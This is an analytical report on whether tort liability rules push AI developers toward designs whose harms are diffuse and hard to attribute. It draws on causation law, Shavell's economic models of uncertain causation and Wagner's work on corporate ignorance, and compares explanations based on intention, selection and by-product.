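# Incentives to make AI-caused harm diffuse and hard to attribute

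## What makes a harm traceable to the company that caused it

A company usually pays for an injury caused by its product only if someone can connect the injury to the product. Courts have struggled with that connection for decades, mostly in cases about chemicals and medicines, and the same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. A harm is *attributable* if someone can show that a particular company's product or act caused it in the individual case. It is *diffuse* if it spreads over so many people, so long a period or so many contributors that no single case shows its cause. If attributable harms cost a company more than diffuse ones, an AI developer might have a reason to prefer designs whose failures cause diffuse harm. Whether that reason exists, and how strong it is, depends on what it takes to trace a harm to a company.

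In one invented case, a man talks with a chatbot about suicide for several weeks and kills himself hours after the last conversation. In another, an AI assistant with ten million users makes each of them slightly worse at judging whether a claim is true.

The man's family can sue the chatbot's maker, and other families have brought similar suits. The victim is identified, only one company is involved, and the family has a dated transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot from only hours before his death. They may still lose, because suicide has many causes and the company will point to the others.

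Users of the assistant have nothing like it. Suppose 20 in every 100 people would fall for a certain fraudulent offer without the assistant, and 21 in 100 would with it. If all ten million users receive the offer, 2.1 million lose money instead of 2 million, so the assistant has caused 100,000 losses. But 20 of every 21 victims would have lost their money anyway, and no victim can tell whether the assistant made the difference.

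### How a harm escapes tracing

The assistant's harm is a small rise in the rate of an injury that was already common. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016), a teaching text on the use of science in court, uses a car crash to explain why such harm is hard to trace. If a passenger climbs out with a broken arm, the crash is the only plausible cause. If the same passenger later develops lung cancer, the crash is one possible cause alongside cigarette smoke, radon gas and asbestos, and doctors usually cannot tell from the disease which was responsible.

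Delay makes this worse. Lung cancer typically appears 20 years or more after the exposure that caused it, and something else could have caused it in that time. *The More We Know, the Less Intelligent We Are?* (Gold, 2010) points out that a claimant could still prove the connection after any number of years if the substance left a recognisable fingerprint in the body, or if only exposed people ever got the disease. Delay is a problem mainly because other evidence is lost in the meantime. People forget the exposure or never suspect it, manufacturers become hard to identify, and some of them go bankrupt. Research also lags. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft restatement of American injury law, notes that nobody can validly study a slow disease until it has appeared, so some people have to go to court before the science exists.

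A harm may also have many contributors. A worker may have breathed asbestos from several suppliers, and a voter may have come across the same false claim in an AI assistant, a search engine and a conversation at work. American law partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to the companies if the claimant sues every company that wrongfully exposed her to the risk, proves that at least one of them injured her, and cannot reasonably be expected to show which.

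Finally, the exposure may have gone unrecorded. A court case that Gold and his co-authors reproduce shows how much records can matter. In 1910 the city of Rochester, New York, negligently let sewage-laden river water, meant for fighting fires, into part of its drinking supply. A factory worker named Stubbs caught typhoid and sued. The city replied that he had to rule out every other source of the disease, including milk, shellfish, house flies, ice and contact with carriers. Yearly totals alone would not have helped him much. Rochester had 223 cases that year, less than a third more than in the worst of the previous nine years, so the outbreak might have looked like an ordinary bad year. But the health officer also had dates, and 180 of the 223 cases fell between August and November. Fifty-eight other people had drunk the water in the affected district and caught typhoid. In 1919 New York's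 highest court held that a jury could reasonably conclude that the water had made Stubbs ill.

### General and specific causation

Courts distinguish *general causation*, which is proof that a product can cause a kind of injury, from *specific causation*, which is proof that the product caused a particular person's injury.

*Differential Etiology* (2021), by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, describes a case loosely based on litigation over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. A woman called Ms. Jones took the drug for several years and then developed type 2 diabetes. Researchers can learn whether the drug causes diabetes by comparing diabetes rates in people who take such drugs and people who do not. But Ms. Jones also had other risk factors: her age, a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent. Scientists mostly study what effects a given cause has, while the court needs to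 know what caused Ms. Jones's diabetes. The expert who testifies about her usually has little evidence beyond the same group studies.

Epidemiologists study disease in populations and do not claim to determine what caused one person's illness. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, describe the inference from a group to an individual as "beyond the limits of epidemiology". Courts make that inference anyway, by treating it as a matter of probability.

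### From a group's risk to one person's case

The calculation uses two quantities. The *background rate* is how often the injury occurs in people not exposed to the product. The *relative risk* (RR) is the rate among exposed people divided by the background rate.

Take a group of exposed people large enough that, without the product, 100 of them would have suffered the injury. With the product, 100 × RR of them suffer it. The product therefore accounts for 100 × (RR − 1) of the injuries. Pick one injured person at random from the group, and the chance that the product was responsible, known as the *probability of causation*, is

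**(RR − 1) / RR**

In Gold's example, 5 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer. The relative risk is 5, so smoking accounts for four out of five cases among the smokers. For the fraud victims, the relative risk is 21/20, or 1.05, so the probability of causation is just under 5 per cent.

Civil courts usually apply a *more-likely-than-not rule*, under which the defendant pays in full if the probability that it caused the injury is above 50 per cent and nothing if it is below. A claimant who has only group figures must therefore show that the product more than doubled the rate of the injury, because the formula exceeds one half only when RR is greater than 2.

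| Relative risk | Injuries for every 100 expected without the product | Injuries the product caused | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 105 | 5 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 1.9 | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| 2.1 | 210 | 110 | 52% |
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 80% |

Liability changes abruptly between 1.9 and 2.1. On these figures alone, a company whose product causes 90 injuries pays for none of them, while one whose product causes 110 may have to pay for all 210. Green and colleagues report that critics object to this all-or-nothing result and that some favour *proportional liability*, under which the defendant would pay the loss multiplied by the probability of causation.

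The formula is simple because it makes several assumptions, the first being that the relative risk reflects a real effect and not a flaw in the study. This is hardest to establish for small effects. Some epidemiologists distrust any relative risk below 2 from a study without random assignment, since an unnoticed difference between the groups could produce it. A claim about a small statistical harm can therefore fail on general causation before anyone considers what caused a particular person's injury.

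The claimant must also resemble the people in the study, in dose and in other risks. Even then, the average may hide large differences between people. A relative risk of 1.5 could mean that everyone's risk rose by half or, in an example that Green and colleagues quote, that a tenth of the people face five times the usual risk and everyone else faces 1.1 times. In that example, the probability of causation would be 80 per cent for the vulnerable tenth and about 9 per cent for the rest. Unless a test can identify the vulnerable people, a court will apply the average of 33 per cent to everyone, and all their claims will fail.

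The formula also makes two assumptions about how the product does its damage. The first is that the product causes new injuries rather than just hastening ones that would have come later. A man who falls ill at 60 instead of 70 because of the product may count as a background case, so the formula understates the chance that the product harmed him. The second is that the product acts independently of other causes. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither separate figure gives the right answer for an asbestos worker who smoked.

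For these reasons the American Law Institute considers a fixed threshold of 2 usually inappropriate. Evidence about the individual can raise or lower the probability that the product caused her disease. Suppose that inherited genes account for half of 100 background cases, and a test shows that the claimant does not carry them. Only the other 50 background cases are then comparable to hers. A product with a relative risk of 1.5 adds another 50 cases, so the probability that it caused her disease is exactly one half. With any higher relative risk, the product more likely than not caused it. Small risks from different companies can also add up. If two solvents each add 60 cases to a background of 100, neither alone accounts for most of the cases, but together they account for 120 of 220, and the Institute's draft would allow a claim against both makers.

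Ruling out other causes works only when those causes are known, so it helps little with a disease whose cases are mostly unexplained. The fraud cases have the same problem, because people fell for such offers long before the assistant existed, for reasons nobody wrote down. The suicide case differs because the transcript may show what the chatbot told the man and how he responded, which a court can weigh alongside whatever else was happening in his life.

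### Injuries with a single known cause

If an injury almost never happens without the product, the relative risk is very high and the probability of causation approaches 100 per cent. Lawyers call such an injury a *signature disease*. Proof that the product can cause the injury (general causation) then provides most of the proof that it caused a particular plaintiff's injury (specific causation).

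Mesothelioma, a cancer that mainly affects the lining of the lungs, comes close to having a single cause. According to Cancer Research UK's *Mesothelioma risk*, asbestos causes around 97 per cent of cases in British men and 83 per cent in British women. Asbestos also causes ordinary lung cancer, but so do many other things, and the disease usually carries no sign of which one caused it.

British figures show how large a gap this creates between two cancers caused by asbestos. The government report *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) counts 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma in 2024. Deaths from asbestos-related lung cancer can only be estimated, at slightly over 2,000 a year. In 2024, assessors for Industrial Injuries Disablement Benefit, a state payment for people with work-related injuries and diseases, recorded 1,680 new cases of mesothelioma and 85 of asbestos-related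 lung cancer. The estimate is uncertain, and one study of British men suggests about half as many lung cancers as mesotheliomas. Even at that ratio, the 85 cases equal only about 7 per cent of the lung cancer deaths. Delay cannot explain the gap, because both cancers take decades to appear. Like courts, the benefit's assessors have to decide about one person at a time.

A signature disease can identify the substance that caused it, but not necessarily the company that made it. In the 1960s doctors began to see a rare vaginal cancer in women in their teens and early twenties, an age group in which it had been unknown. Researchers traced it to DES, a synthetic hormone that the patients' mothers had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. There was no competing cause, but several companies had sold the drug, and many of the daughters could not find out which one had made the pills their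 mothers took. Some courts therefore divided liability among the manufacturers by market share.

### Which costs depend on proof in the single case

A harm can cost a company money through civil suits, regulators, customers and the press. Of these, only civil suits for damages normally require specific causation.

A regulator can act on general causation alone, and with much less certainty than a court requires. Pierce, in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), describes an agency that restricts a substance because it might cause ten early deaths from cancer a year, when the evidence is consistent with anything from zero to a hundred. The agency does not have to link the substance to any particular patient. Pierce found that only a handful of substances had led to both regulation and an award of damages, while thousands of regulated substances could rarely, if ever,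 support a successful suit. A harm that no single case can prove may therefore still cost a company money through regulation, provided that somebody has measured it. But Pierce also counted 48,523 unregulated man-made chemicals in commercial use, about 80 per cent of which had never undergone any toxicity test.

Customers and journalists can react to a harm without legal proof of what caused it. A newspaper can report the chatbot conversations and the man's death long before a court decides whether one led to the other, and readers can cancel their chatbot subscriptions the same day. They could react just as strongly to 100,000 extra fraud victims, but someone would first have to detect the increase by comparing fraud rates among people who use the assistant and people who don't.

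## The case that liability pushes companies toward harms no one can trace

Suppose one company makes both the chatbot in the suicide case and the assistant that makes its users easier to defraud. It may have to pay for the suicide, but it will almost certainly never pay damages for the 100,000 extra losses to fraud. It therefore has a financial reason to spend its safety budget on preventing suicides and neglect the fraud. The stronger *steering claim* is that developers choose designs whose harms are harder to trace, because traced harms cost them more.

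A company can shift toward less traceable harms without anyone there wanting to hide anything. Managers might compare two versions of a product and ask the lawyers to estimate what each would cost in lawsuits. The estimate would be high for a version that sometimes injures an identifiable person and leaves a transcript to prove it, and near zero for one that slightly raises the rate of a common injury. If the managers pick the version with the lower estimate, they pick the less traceable harm, even if they never discussed traceability. The same thing could happen without any estimates if the company withdraws features that attract lawsuits and keeps the rest.

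### Paying for more or less harm than one causes

Economists often judge a liability rule by comparing what a party expects to pay with the harm it expects to cause. If the two are equal, the party takes a risk only when the benefit exceeds the expected harm. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, worked out what happens when courts cannot always tell who caused an accident.

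In his model, a party decides whether to carry on a risky activity, such as running a chemical plant. Every accident costs 1,000. There is a 10 per cent chance of an accident from natural causes whatever the party does, and the activity adds a further 30 per cent chance. The activity therefore causes expected losses of 300, and the party should go ahead only if it values the activity at more than that. The party cares only about money. Liability is *strict*, meaning the party pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

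When the cause of an accident isn't obvious, a court has to estimate the probability that the defendant was responsible, and it can find the defendant liable only if that probability is above 50%.

Suppose that two-thirds of the party's own accidents and half of the natural ones look ambiguous. Then there is a 20 per cent chance of an ambiguous accident that the party caused and a 5 per cent chance of an ambiguous natural one. The probability of causation for an ambiguous accident is 20/25, or 80 per cent, so the party pays for all of them, including those it did not cause. It also pays for the accidents that are plainly its own, which have a 10 per cent chance. Its expected liability is 350, so it will give up an activity worth 320 that it ought to carry on.

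Now suppose that a fifth of the party's accidents look ambiguous, but three-quarters of the natural ones do. The chance of an ambiguous accident becomes 6 per cent from the party and 7.5 per cent from natural causes. The probability of causation falls to 44 per cent, so the party pays for no ambiguous accidents. Its expected liability is 240, and it will carry on an activity worth 270 even though the activity causes losses of 300.

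Proportional liability removes both errors. In the first case, the party's expected payment is 200 for ambiguous accidents, at 800 each, plus 100 for accidents that are clearly its own. In the second, it is 60 for ambiguous accidents, at about 444 each, plus 240 for accidents that are clearly its own.

| Party's accidents that look ambiguous | Natural accidents that look ambiguous | Probability of causation in ambiguous cases | Expected liability, more-likely-than-not rule | Expected liability, proportional rule |
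|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 80% | 350 | 300 |
| 1/5 | 3/4 | 44% | 240 | 300 |

The match is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the party causes an accident, *n* the chance of a natural one, *L* the loss, and *a* and *b* the shares of each kind that look ambiguous. Under proportional liability the party expects to pay

**p(1 − a)L + (pa + nb) × [pa / (pa + nb)] × L = pL**

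The first term covers accidents that the party clearly caused. In the second term, the chance of an ambiguous accident cancels the denominator of the probability of causation, leaving *paL*. The total always equals the harm the party causes, no matter how many accidents are ambiguous.

The more-likely-than-not rule can also lead a party to spend too little on safety. In another of Shavell's examples, the natural risk is 30 per cent and the party's own risk is 10 per cent, which precautions would cut to 8 per cent. Half of the accidents the party causes look ambiguous in origin, and it is never liable for those because the probability that it caused them is at most 20 per cent. Precautions costing 15 would prevent losses of 20 but save the party only 10 in liability, so it will not take them. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 2000), a survey of the economics of causation, gives the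 general result that if a company's liability leaves out some of the harm its care could prevent, the company will take too little care and may also do too much of the risky activity.

The effect is weaker under *negligence*, the more common rule, which makes a party pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful party owes nothing, so even a moderate chance of having to pay is a strong reason to be careful. Shavell found that this incentive fails only if the party would escape liability in a large share of cases. In his example, precautions costing 18 would reduce expected losses from 30 to 10, but a careless party would pay for only half of the accidents it caused. Its expected liability would be 15, so it would save money by being careless. Diffuse harms are a much more extreme case, because a company may escape liability for all of them.

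### When a company can choose how traceable its harm is

In Shavell's model, a party decides whether to act and how careful to be. It cannot change how easy its accidents are to recognise, because the model fixes the shares of accidents with ambiguous causes. The claim that liability pushes companies toward untraceable harms adds that choice.

In the 240 example, if the party could raise the ambiguous share of its own accidents from a fifth to a quarter, its expected liability would fall from 240 to 225 without preventing any accidents. If the share rose any higher, the party would cause most of the ambiguous accidents and have to pay for all of them, so its expected liability would jump to about 375. Making harm harder to recognise therefore saves money only if enough similar injuries happen for other reasons. A company whose product slightly raises the rate of a common injury can hide its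 cases among natural ones, but a company whose product causes a signature disease such as mesothelioma cannot.

Harm can be hard to trace when other companies, as well as natural causes, could have produced it. Shavell describes two parties who would each gain 75 from an activity that causes expected losses of 100. Neither would act alone, because a court would know whom to blame and the party would pay the full 100. If both act, a court can't tell who caused half of the accidents each one causes. Each party is exactly 50 per cent likely to have caused any one of these ambiguous accidents, and liability requires a probability above 50 per cent, so neither pays for them. Each then expects to pay 50, for a net gain of 25, so both go ahead. By agreeing to act together, they create the uncertainty that protects them. AI products often involve several companies, and the *International AI Safety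 Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. However, companies divide the work for many ordinary reasons, so the division alone is not evidence that liability is pushing them toward untraceable harms.

An example invented for this report extends Shavell's reasoning. A company can choose between two equally useful and equally expensive designs for an AI product. Design A causes ten injuries, each costing the victim $10 million. The injuries are unusual and well recorded, so nine of the ten victims can prove what caused theirs, and the company pays $90 million. Design B adds 30 injuries of the same size to 300 that would have happened among its users anyway. The relative risk is 330/300, or 1.1, and the probability that the product caused any given injury is about 9 per cent. No victim can satisfy the more-likely-than-not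 rule on those figures, so the company pays nothing.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries the product causes | 10 | 30 |
| True cost | $100 million | $300 million |
| Liability, more-likely-than-not rule | $90 million | $0 |
| Liability, proportional rule | $90–100 million | $300 million |

If the company considers only its own costs, it will choose B, which does three times as much harm, even if B costs $80 million more to build. Under proportional liability, each of the 330 injured users could claim 30/330 of $10 million, or about $909,000. Those claims total $300 million, so the company would choose A.

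About $273 million of that money would go to the 300 users whom the product did not injure. The 30 injured users would share about $27 million, less than a tenth of what they lost, and nobody could tell which users were which. Proportional liability gives the company the right incentive here, but it compensates victims poorly.

Shavell discusses several such drawbacks. More people would sue, since a claimant with a 9 per cent probability of causation has no case under the present rule. More suits would go to trial, because the two sides could argue over the exact probability and not just over whether it exceeds one half. Many people also think it unfair to make a party pay for harm it probably did not cause. Shavell considers this objection weaker when the defendant is a large firm and the penalty is money, which an insurer often pays. He does not recommend a general change to the law, but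 sees a case for some form of proportional liability where uncertainty about causes is common, as with many environmental and health risks. Courts had already moved in that direction when they divided liability for DES by market share.

### Choosing not to know

Under proportional liability, the company would pay nothing for Design B unless someone had measured the 30 extra injuries. The company is usually best placed to measure them, but it may be better off not knowing.

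*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) makes this argument about chemicals and other products that may cause disease years later. To win such a case, a victim must produce research showing that the product can cause the disease. Victims can rarely pay for that research, and governments test few substances. By 1987 the American government had run animal cancer tests on 308 of the 594 substances its agencies had nominated, and each study took about six to eight years. Outsiders may not know what to test, since trade-secret law often lets manufacturers conceal what their products contain. If the manufacturer does no research, there will usually be none, and the victim will lose. If it does research and finds a hazard, it gives future claimants their evidence. Wagner calls these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge".

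Thorough testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some courts excuse a company that did all the testing the science of the time allowed, even if a hazard came to light later. Others do not, and claimants can often choose where to sue. New Jersey's highest court accepted this defence in a drug case in 1984 and rejected it in an asbestos case in 1986. A jury may also decide that a good testing programme fell slightly short. The company then loses the defence, and the claimant can use any bad test results against it.

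Wagner faults manufacturers for leaving gaps that ordinary testing could fill, not for failing to answer questions that nobody can answer. For example, researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Courts make the victim bear the burden of both kinds of uncertainty.

The argument applies only to some harms. If a product injures people immediately or causes a signature disease, victims can usually prove the cause without the manufacturer's research, so ignorance does little to protect the manufacturer from liability. A manufacturer might therefore test carefully for sudden failures and hardly at all for slow increases in a common disease.

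Wagner cites the fact that most chemicals in commerce are untested as evidence that manufacturers do choose ignorance. This would follow if she is right, but manufacturers might also skip tests simply because tests cost money. Pierce opposed Wagner's proposed reform but agreed that she had documented the deterrent to testing well. He added that nobody could know how much harm the deterrent did.

The formula for the probability of causation also limits the argument. If the maker of the AI assistant ran a study and found a relative risk of 1.05 for fraud, a typical victim could not win a lawsuit with that result, because it is far below 2. A study could hurt the company in court mainly if it might reveal a larger relative risk, or a smaller group of users who are especially vulnerable. Under proportional liability, even a finding of 1.05 would be worth money to claimants. Wagner suggested that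 this might make companies less willing to test, since only a company with no test results could be sure of paying nothing. Proportional liability removes the reason to choose Design B, but it could also make companies more reluctant to find out what Design B does.

Regulators can act on a small relative risk, but they too need someone to measure it. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) extended the argument to environmental law. Most American environmental statutes did not require companies to study how their pollution affected health, and a company that volunteered bad news was more likely to face fines and new restrictions than to be rewarded. Companies with a lot at stake also had reason to attack public research that linked them to harm.

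Wagner returned to the subject in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), where she described control of research as a business strategy. She says a corporation can sometimes spend less by controlling what scientists learn than by giving up a profitable but harmful activity. She wants tort law, the law of civil injuries, to make large companies investigate widespread harms that they have deliberately left unstudied. Her proposal builds on *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), in which Lahav points out that claimants cannot afford the necessary studies and that defendants often benefit if nobody does them.

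### Making companies liable for failing to test

If ignorance protects companies, the law could penalise ignorance directly. Margaret Berger, a law professor, proposed in 1997 that victims of toxic products should no longer have to prove causation. As Pierce describes the proposal, a claimant would show that she was exposed to a substance, that she had the kind of injury it might cause, and that the company had failed to test it adequately or to warn the public. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the substance could not have caused the injury or that something else did. Berger would also have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit, to give them a reason to find out about their products. Wagner proposed a similar reform the same year, but it gave immunity to manufacturers that tested their product comprehensively and found it safe.

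Under either scheme, an untested product becomes a legal risk. If the maker of Design B had never looked for the extra injuries, it could no longer rely on a relative risk of 1.1 for protection.

Pierce objected that courts would have to decide how much testing is enough and would do it badly. He imagined a man with cancer who has drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. Neither seller could prove that its drink was harmless or that something else had caused the disease, so each would have to show that it had tested adequately. The cheapest useful laboratory test cost less than $10,000, while the research and testing needed to get a new drug approved cost about $231 million on average. Courts had sometimes found even the testing required for drug approval inadequate. Pierce predicted a flood of lawsuits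 and the loss of many useful products.

Berger later proposed a narrower remedy with Twerski, for drugs that people take for comfort or lifestyle rather than to treat a disease. Under the proposal in *Uncertainty and Informed Choice* (Berger and Twerski, 2005), if a company failed to disclose a possible risk that it knew about or would have found through reasonable testing, a patient who would otherwise have refused the drug could claim damages for losing that choice. She would not have to prove that the drug injured her, but she would not receive full compensation for the injury. Berger and Twerski argued that without such a remedy, drug companies would have little incentive to discover uncertain risks or warn about them.

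Their main example was Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that many women blamed for birth defects. Bernstein (2005), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, replied that the example undermined the proposal. He wrote that no sound evidence had ever shown that Bendectin caused birth defects, that leading experts agreed it did not, and that it prevented serious harm to some patients. Its maker could still have lost under the proposed rule for failing to prove that the drug was completely safe. Bernstein expected companies to respond with so many warnings that patients would ignore the important ones, and to stop researching the kinds of drugs most likely to attract lawsuits. He argued that a few large defeats could drive a safe product off the market even if companies won most cases.

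These objections concern the drawbacks of the remedies. Neither Pierce nor Bernstein shows that companies have good reason to test under the present rule, and Pierce concedes that they often do not. But the objections do show that the incentive is hard to remove, because a rule that makes companies pay for untested products will sometimes make them pay for harmless ones. Berger and Twerski mention an alternative from the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, which would shift the burden of proof only when the defendant is responsible for the uncertainty. That rule would more closely target the conduct that the steering claim describes, although a court would first have to work out why the evidence was missing.

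### What AI developers may prefer not to ask

An AI developer's liability can also depend on what it knew. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines how American law might treat harmful statements by chatbots. In one of its examples, a version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

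A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person generally has to show only that the defendant should have known it was false. Henderson and colleagues warned that where the law requires proof of at least recklessness, developers might try to avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

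Correcting a model can create the same kind of evidence as testing a chemical. Developers often train a model on human feedback, with people rating its answers or writing better ones. This makes harmful statements rarer, but it may also show that the company knew its model could produce them.

Another American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, could influence chatbot design. It protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. A chatbot that only repeats passages from websites might keep this protection even if some passages encourage suicide. If the developer trains it to write safer answers in its own words, the developer might lose the protection and become liable for any harmful answers that remain. Henderson and colleagues thought this could push developers toward systems that rely on other people's text. This is close to the steering claim,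 because developers would be choosing a design partly based on whom the law would blame. The legal question was still unsettled when Henderson and colleagues wrote.

Henderson and colleagues also identified pressures in the other direction. Under a negligence rule, efforts to correct a model may count as reasonable care. Courts can also treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge if a defendant believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Developers already know their models make some false statements. But in copyright cases courts have required knowledge of particular violations, not just of a general risk, and they might do the same for AI. Henderson and colleagues proposed that a developer who would not otherwise be liable should not become liable by trying in good faith to remove false statements.

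The article analyses incentives and does not show that developers have stopped looking for harms. It describes regular *red-teaming*, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful outputs. Red-teaming finds outputs that someone can quote, such as a defamatory sentence or instructions for a weapon, and if one of these leads to an injury, the injury may be attributable. It would not reveal that an assistant had raised its users' fraud losses by 5 per cent. A developer could therefore check individual outputs diligently and still know almost nothing about diffuse harm.

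Even after an incident, companies have an incentive not to know what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, reports that insurers and their customers sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers to limit liability. They hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, which keeps other companies from learning from the incident. The paper cites evidence of this from cyberattack insurance and expects the same with AI.

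### What the steering claim predicts

If the steering claim is true, companies should behave differently when traceability changes, even if the harm does not. Suppose Design B costs $50 million more to build than Design A, but the company chooses B because it avoids $90 million of liability. Then the records for Design A get worse, so only four of its ten victims can prove their cases, although both designs are as harmful as before. The liability for A falls to $40 million, and the company switches to A.

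In this example, worse records reduce the total harm from $300 million to $100 million because they remove the company's reason to prefer the more harmful design. Conversely, a reform that makes only attributable harms easier to prove might push companies toward diffuse harms.

A company that steers toward diffuse harm and one that merely neglects it will both start to reduce that harm once victims can trace it. But if the penalty for attributable harm rises, only the company that steers has a reason to move to a design with more diffuse harm. Evidence of such a move would favour the steering claim, though a company might produce a similar pattern just by moving safety staff from diffuse harms to attributable ones.

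Real cases are harder to interpret because traceability rarely changes alone. A study that lets victims trace a harm may also be how the company, newspapers and regulators first learn of it. The company might then fix the problem because it cares about its customers or reputation rather than because of liability. The most useful cases are those where the company already knew about the harm and only other people's ability to detect or prove it changed, as when a factory knows which days an inspector will measure its emissions. Evidence that companies avoid damages in other ways is less useful. A company that moves hazardous work to a small firm with no money to pay victims has escaped liability, but the harm may be as easy to trace as before.

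## The case that untraceable harm is a by-product, or is punished in the end

One reply to the steering claim is that nobody chooses diffuse harm, because AI products would cause it under any law. Another is that companies are eventually punished for it, once researchers, prosecutors and courts have added up the small losses. Either reply could be true without the other, since a developer might cause diffuse harm unintentionally and never be punished, or choose it deliberately and be punished heavily 15 years later.

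### Many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many government officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum (1996) applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a computerized society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recounts her argument that no single person in a software company makes every decision about a program. Several teams write its parts and borrow others from outside, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware that may also fail.

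Machine learning adds more people. One group defines the task and chooses the data, another picks a type of model, others train many versions and keep the best, and others monitor the model in use. Small companies often start from a model a large company has already trained, so the work of many people becomes one component of the next product.

The assistant that makes its users easier to defraud could have come about this way. A data supplier provided mostly confident writing, and the model developer's raters preferred answers without caveats. An application builder removed the links to sources to tidy the screen, and a bank put the assistant in an app that customers use in a hurry. Each had an ordinary reason for its choice and didn't need to think about lawsuits.

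Knowledge is divided too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them. The companies that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step may be liable for an error, while the designer of the memory component that caused it is not. It finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability along this chain. Some of the gaps are therefore accidents of older law, though companies can still exploit them.

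The number of people who contributed to a harm within a single company matters less for liability than for moral blame. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, notes that a court can fine an organisation without deciding whether it is a moral agent. The family in the suicide case can sue the chatbot's maker without identifying the responsible engineer. Having many contributors protects companies mainly when those contributors work for different companies.

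A few developers supply the models behind many AI products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it. If such a fault causes 100 extra fraud losses in each of 1,000 applications, each application's builder may notice nothing, but the model's developer has contributed to all 100,000. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median rating of general-purpose AI developers' responsibility for addressing risks was 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. These ratings are opinions and would not prove causation in court.

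Thompson also denies that nobody is responsible when many people contribute to a harm. If "someone else would have done it" were a valid excuse, it would clear every one of them. An executive who could not have foreseen a particular mistake may still have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. People who learn that their organisation's structure causes harm, and can change it, become responsible if they leave it as it is. Thompson would have organisations appoint overseers in advance, so that everyone knows whom to blame if nobody fixes the structure. By the same reasoning, a developer that discovers a diffuse harm and keeps the design can no longer call the harm a mere by-product.

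### Small effects at great scale

When many companies are involved in a product, it is difficult to tell which one caused a harm, but this does not explain why the harm is spread so thinly. Defenders of the by-product explanation can attribute that to how widely general-purpose products are used. Millions of people use them for thousands of purposes, so almost any design change makes many outcomes slightly more or less likely.

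Ordinary testing also misses small harms. If a developer tried the assistant on 1,000 people before release, it would expect about 210 fraud victims instead of 200, a difference that chance could easily produce. A fault that doubled the number of victims would be obvious, and the developer would probably fix it. The harms that remain after testing will therefore tend to be small and visible only in statistics, even if the developer cares equally about every kind of harm.

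Some error is also normal in machine learning. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is 94 per cent accurate, whose developers can describe any particular mistake as expected. If careless maintenance lowered its accuracy to 92 per cent, it would make 80 mistakes among 1,000 patients instead of 60, and the chance that carelessness caused any one of them would be 20/80, or 25 per cent. No patient could show that the mistake in her case was one of the extra 20, although nobody designed the system to make harm untraceable.

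This explains well why diffuse harms exist, but it does not show how large they have to be. The developer could have tested the assistant on far more people. If it chose not to because no victim could sue, the lack of liability still affected how much harm the product caused.

### Intention, selection and by-product

Products could also come to cause mostly diffuse harm through selection, without anyone intending it, because lawsuits drive products with traceable harms off the market and the others survive. Suppose companies sell 100 AI products, half of which cause traceable harm and half diffuse harm, and no company redesigns its products. Each year, lawsuits remove a fifth of the remaining products that cause traceable harm. After five years only 16 of those 50 are left, so three-quarters of the surviving products cause diffuse harm. After ten years the share is about nine in ten.

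Selection removes the products that attract successful or expensive lawsuits, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones. It becomes deliberate if managers see a rival withdraw a product after a lawsuit and then avoid similar designs because the harm would be easy to prove.

The three explanations predict different responses when the penalty for attributable harm rises.

| | New designs | Products already on sale | Internal records |
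|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Cause more diffuse harm | Companies replace them with products whose harm is harder to trace | Compare designs by what victims could prove |
| Selection | Cause no more diffuse harm than before | Those with traceable harms disappear after lawsuits | Show withdrawals in response to lawsuits |
| By-product | Cause no more diffuse harm than before | Companies repair traceable faults and keep selling | Explain designs by cost, speed or usefulness |

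The amount of diffuse harm is a better guide to a company's intentions than its share of all harm, because a company that fixes its traceable faults raises that share without adding any diffuse harm. Timing also helps distinguish intention from selection through lawsuits, since a company can deliberately change a product before anyone has sued, while selection starts only once there are lawsuits.

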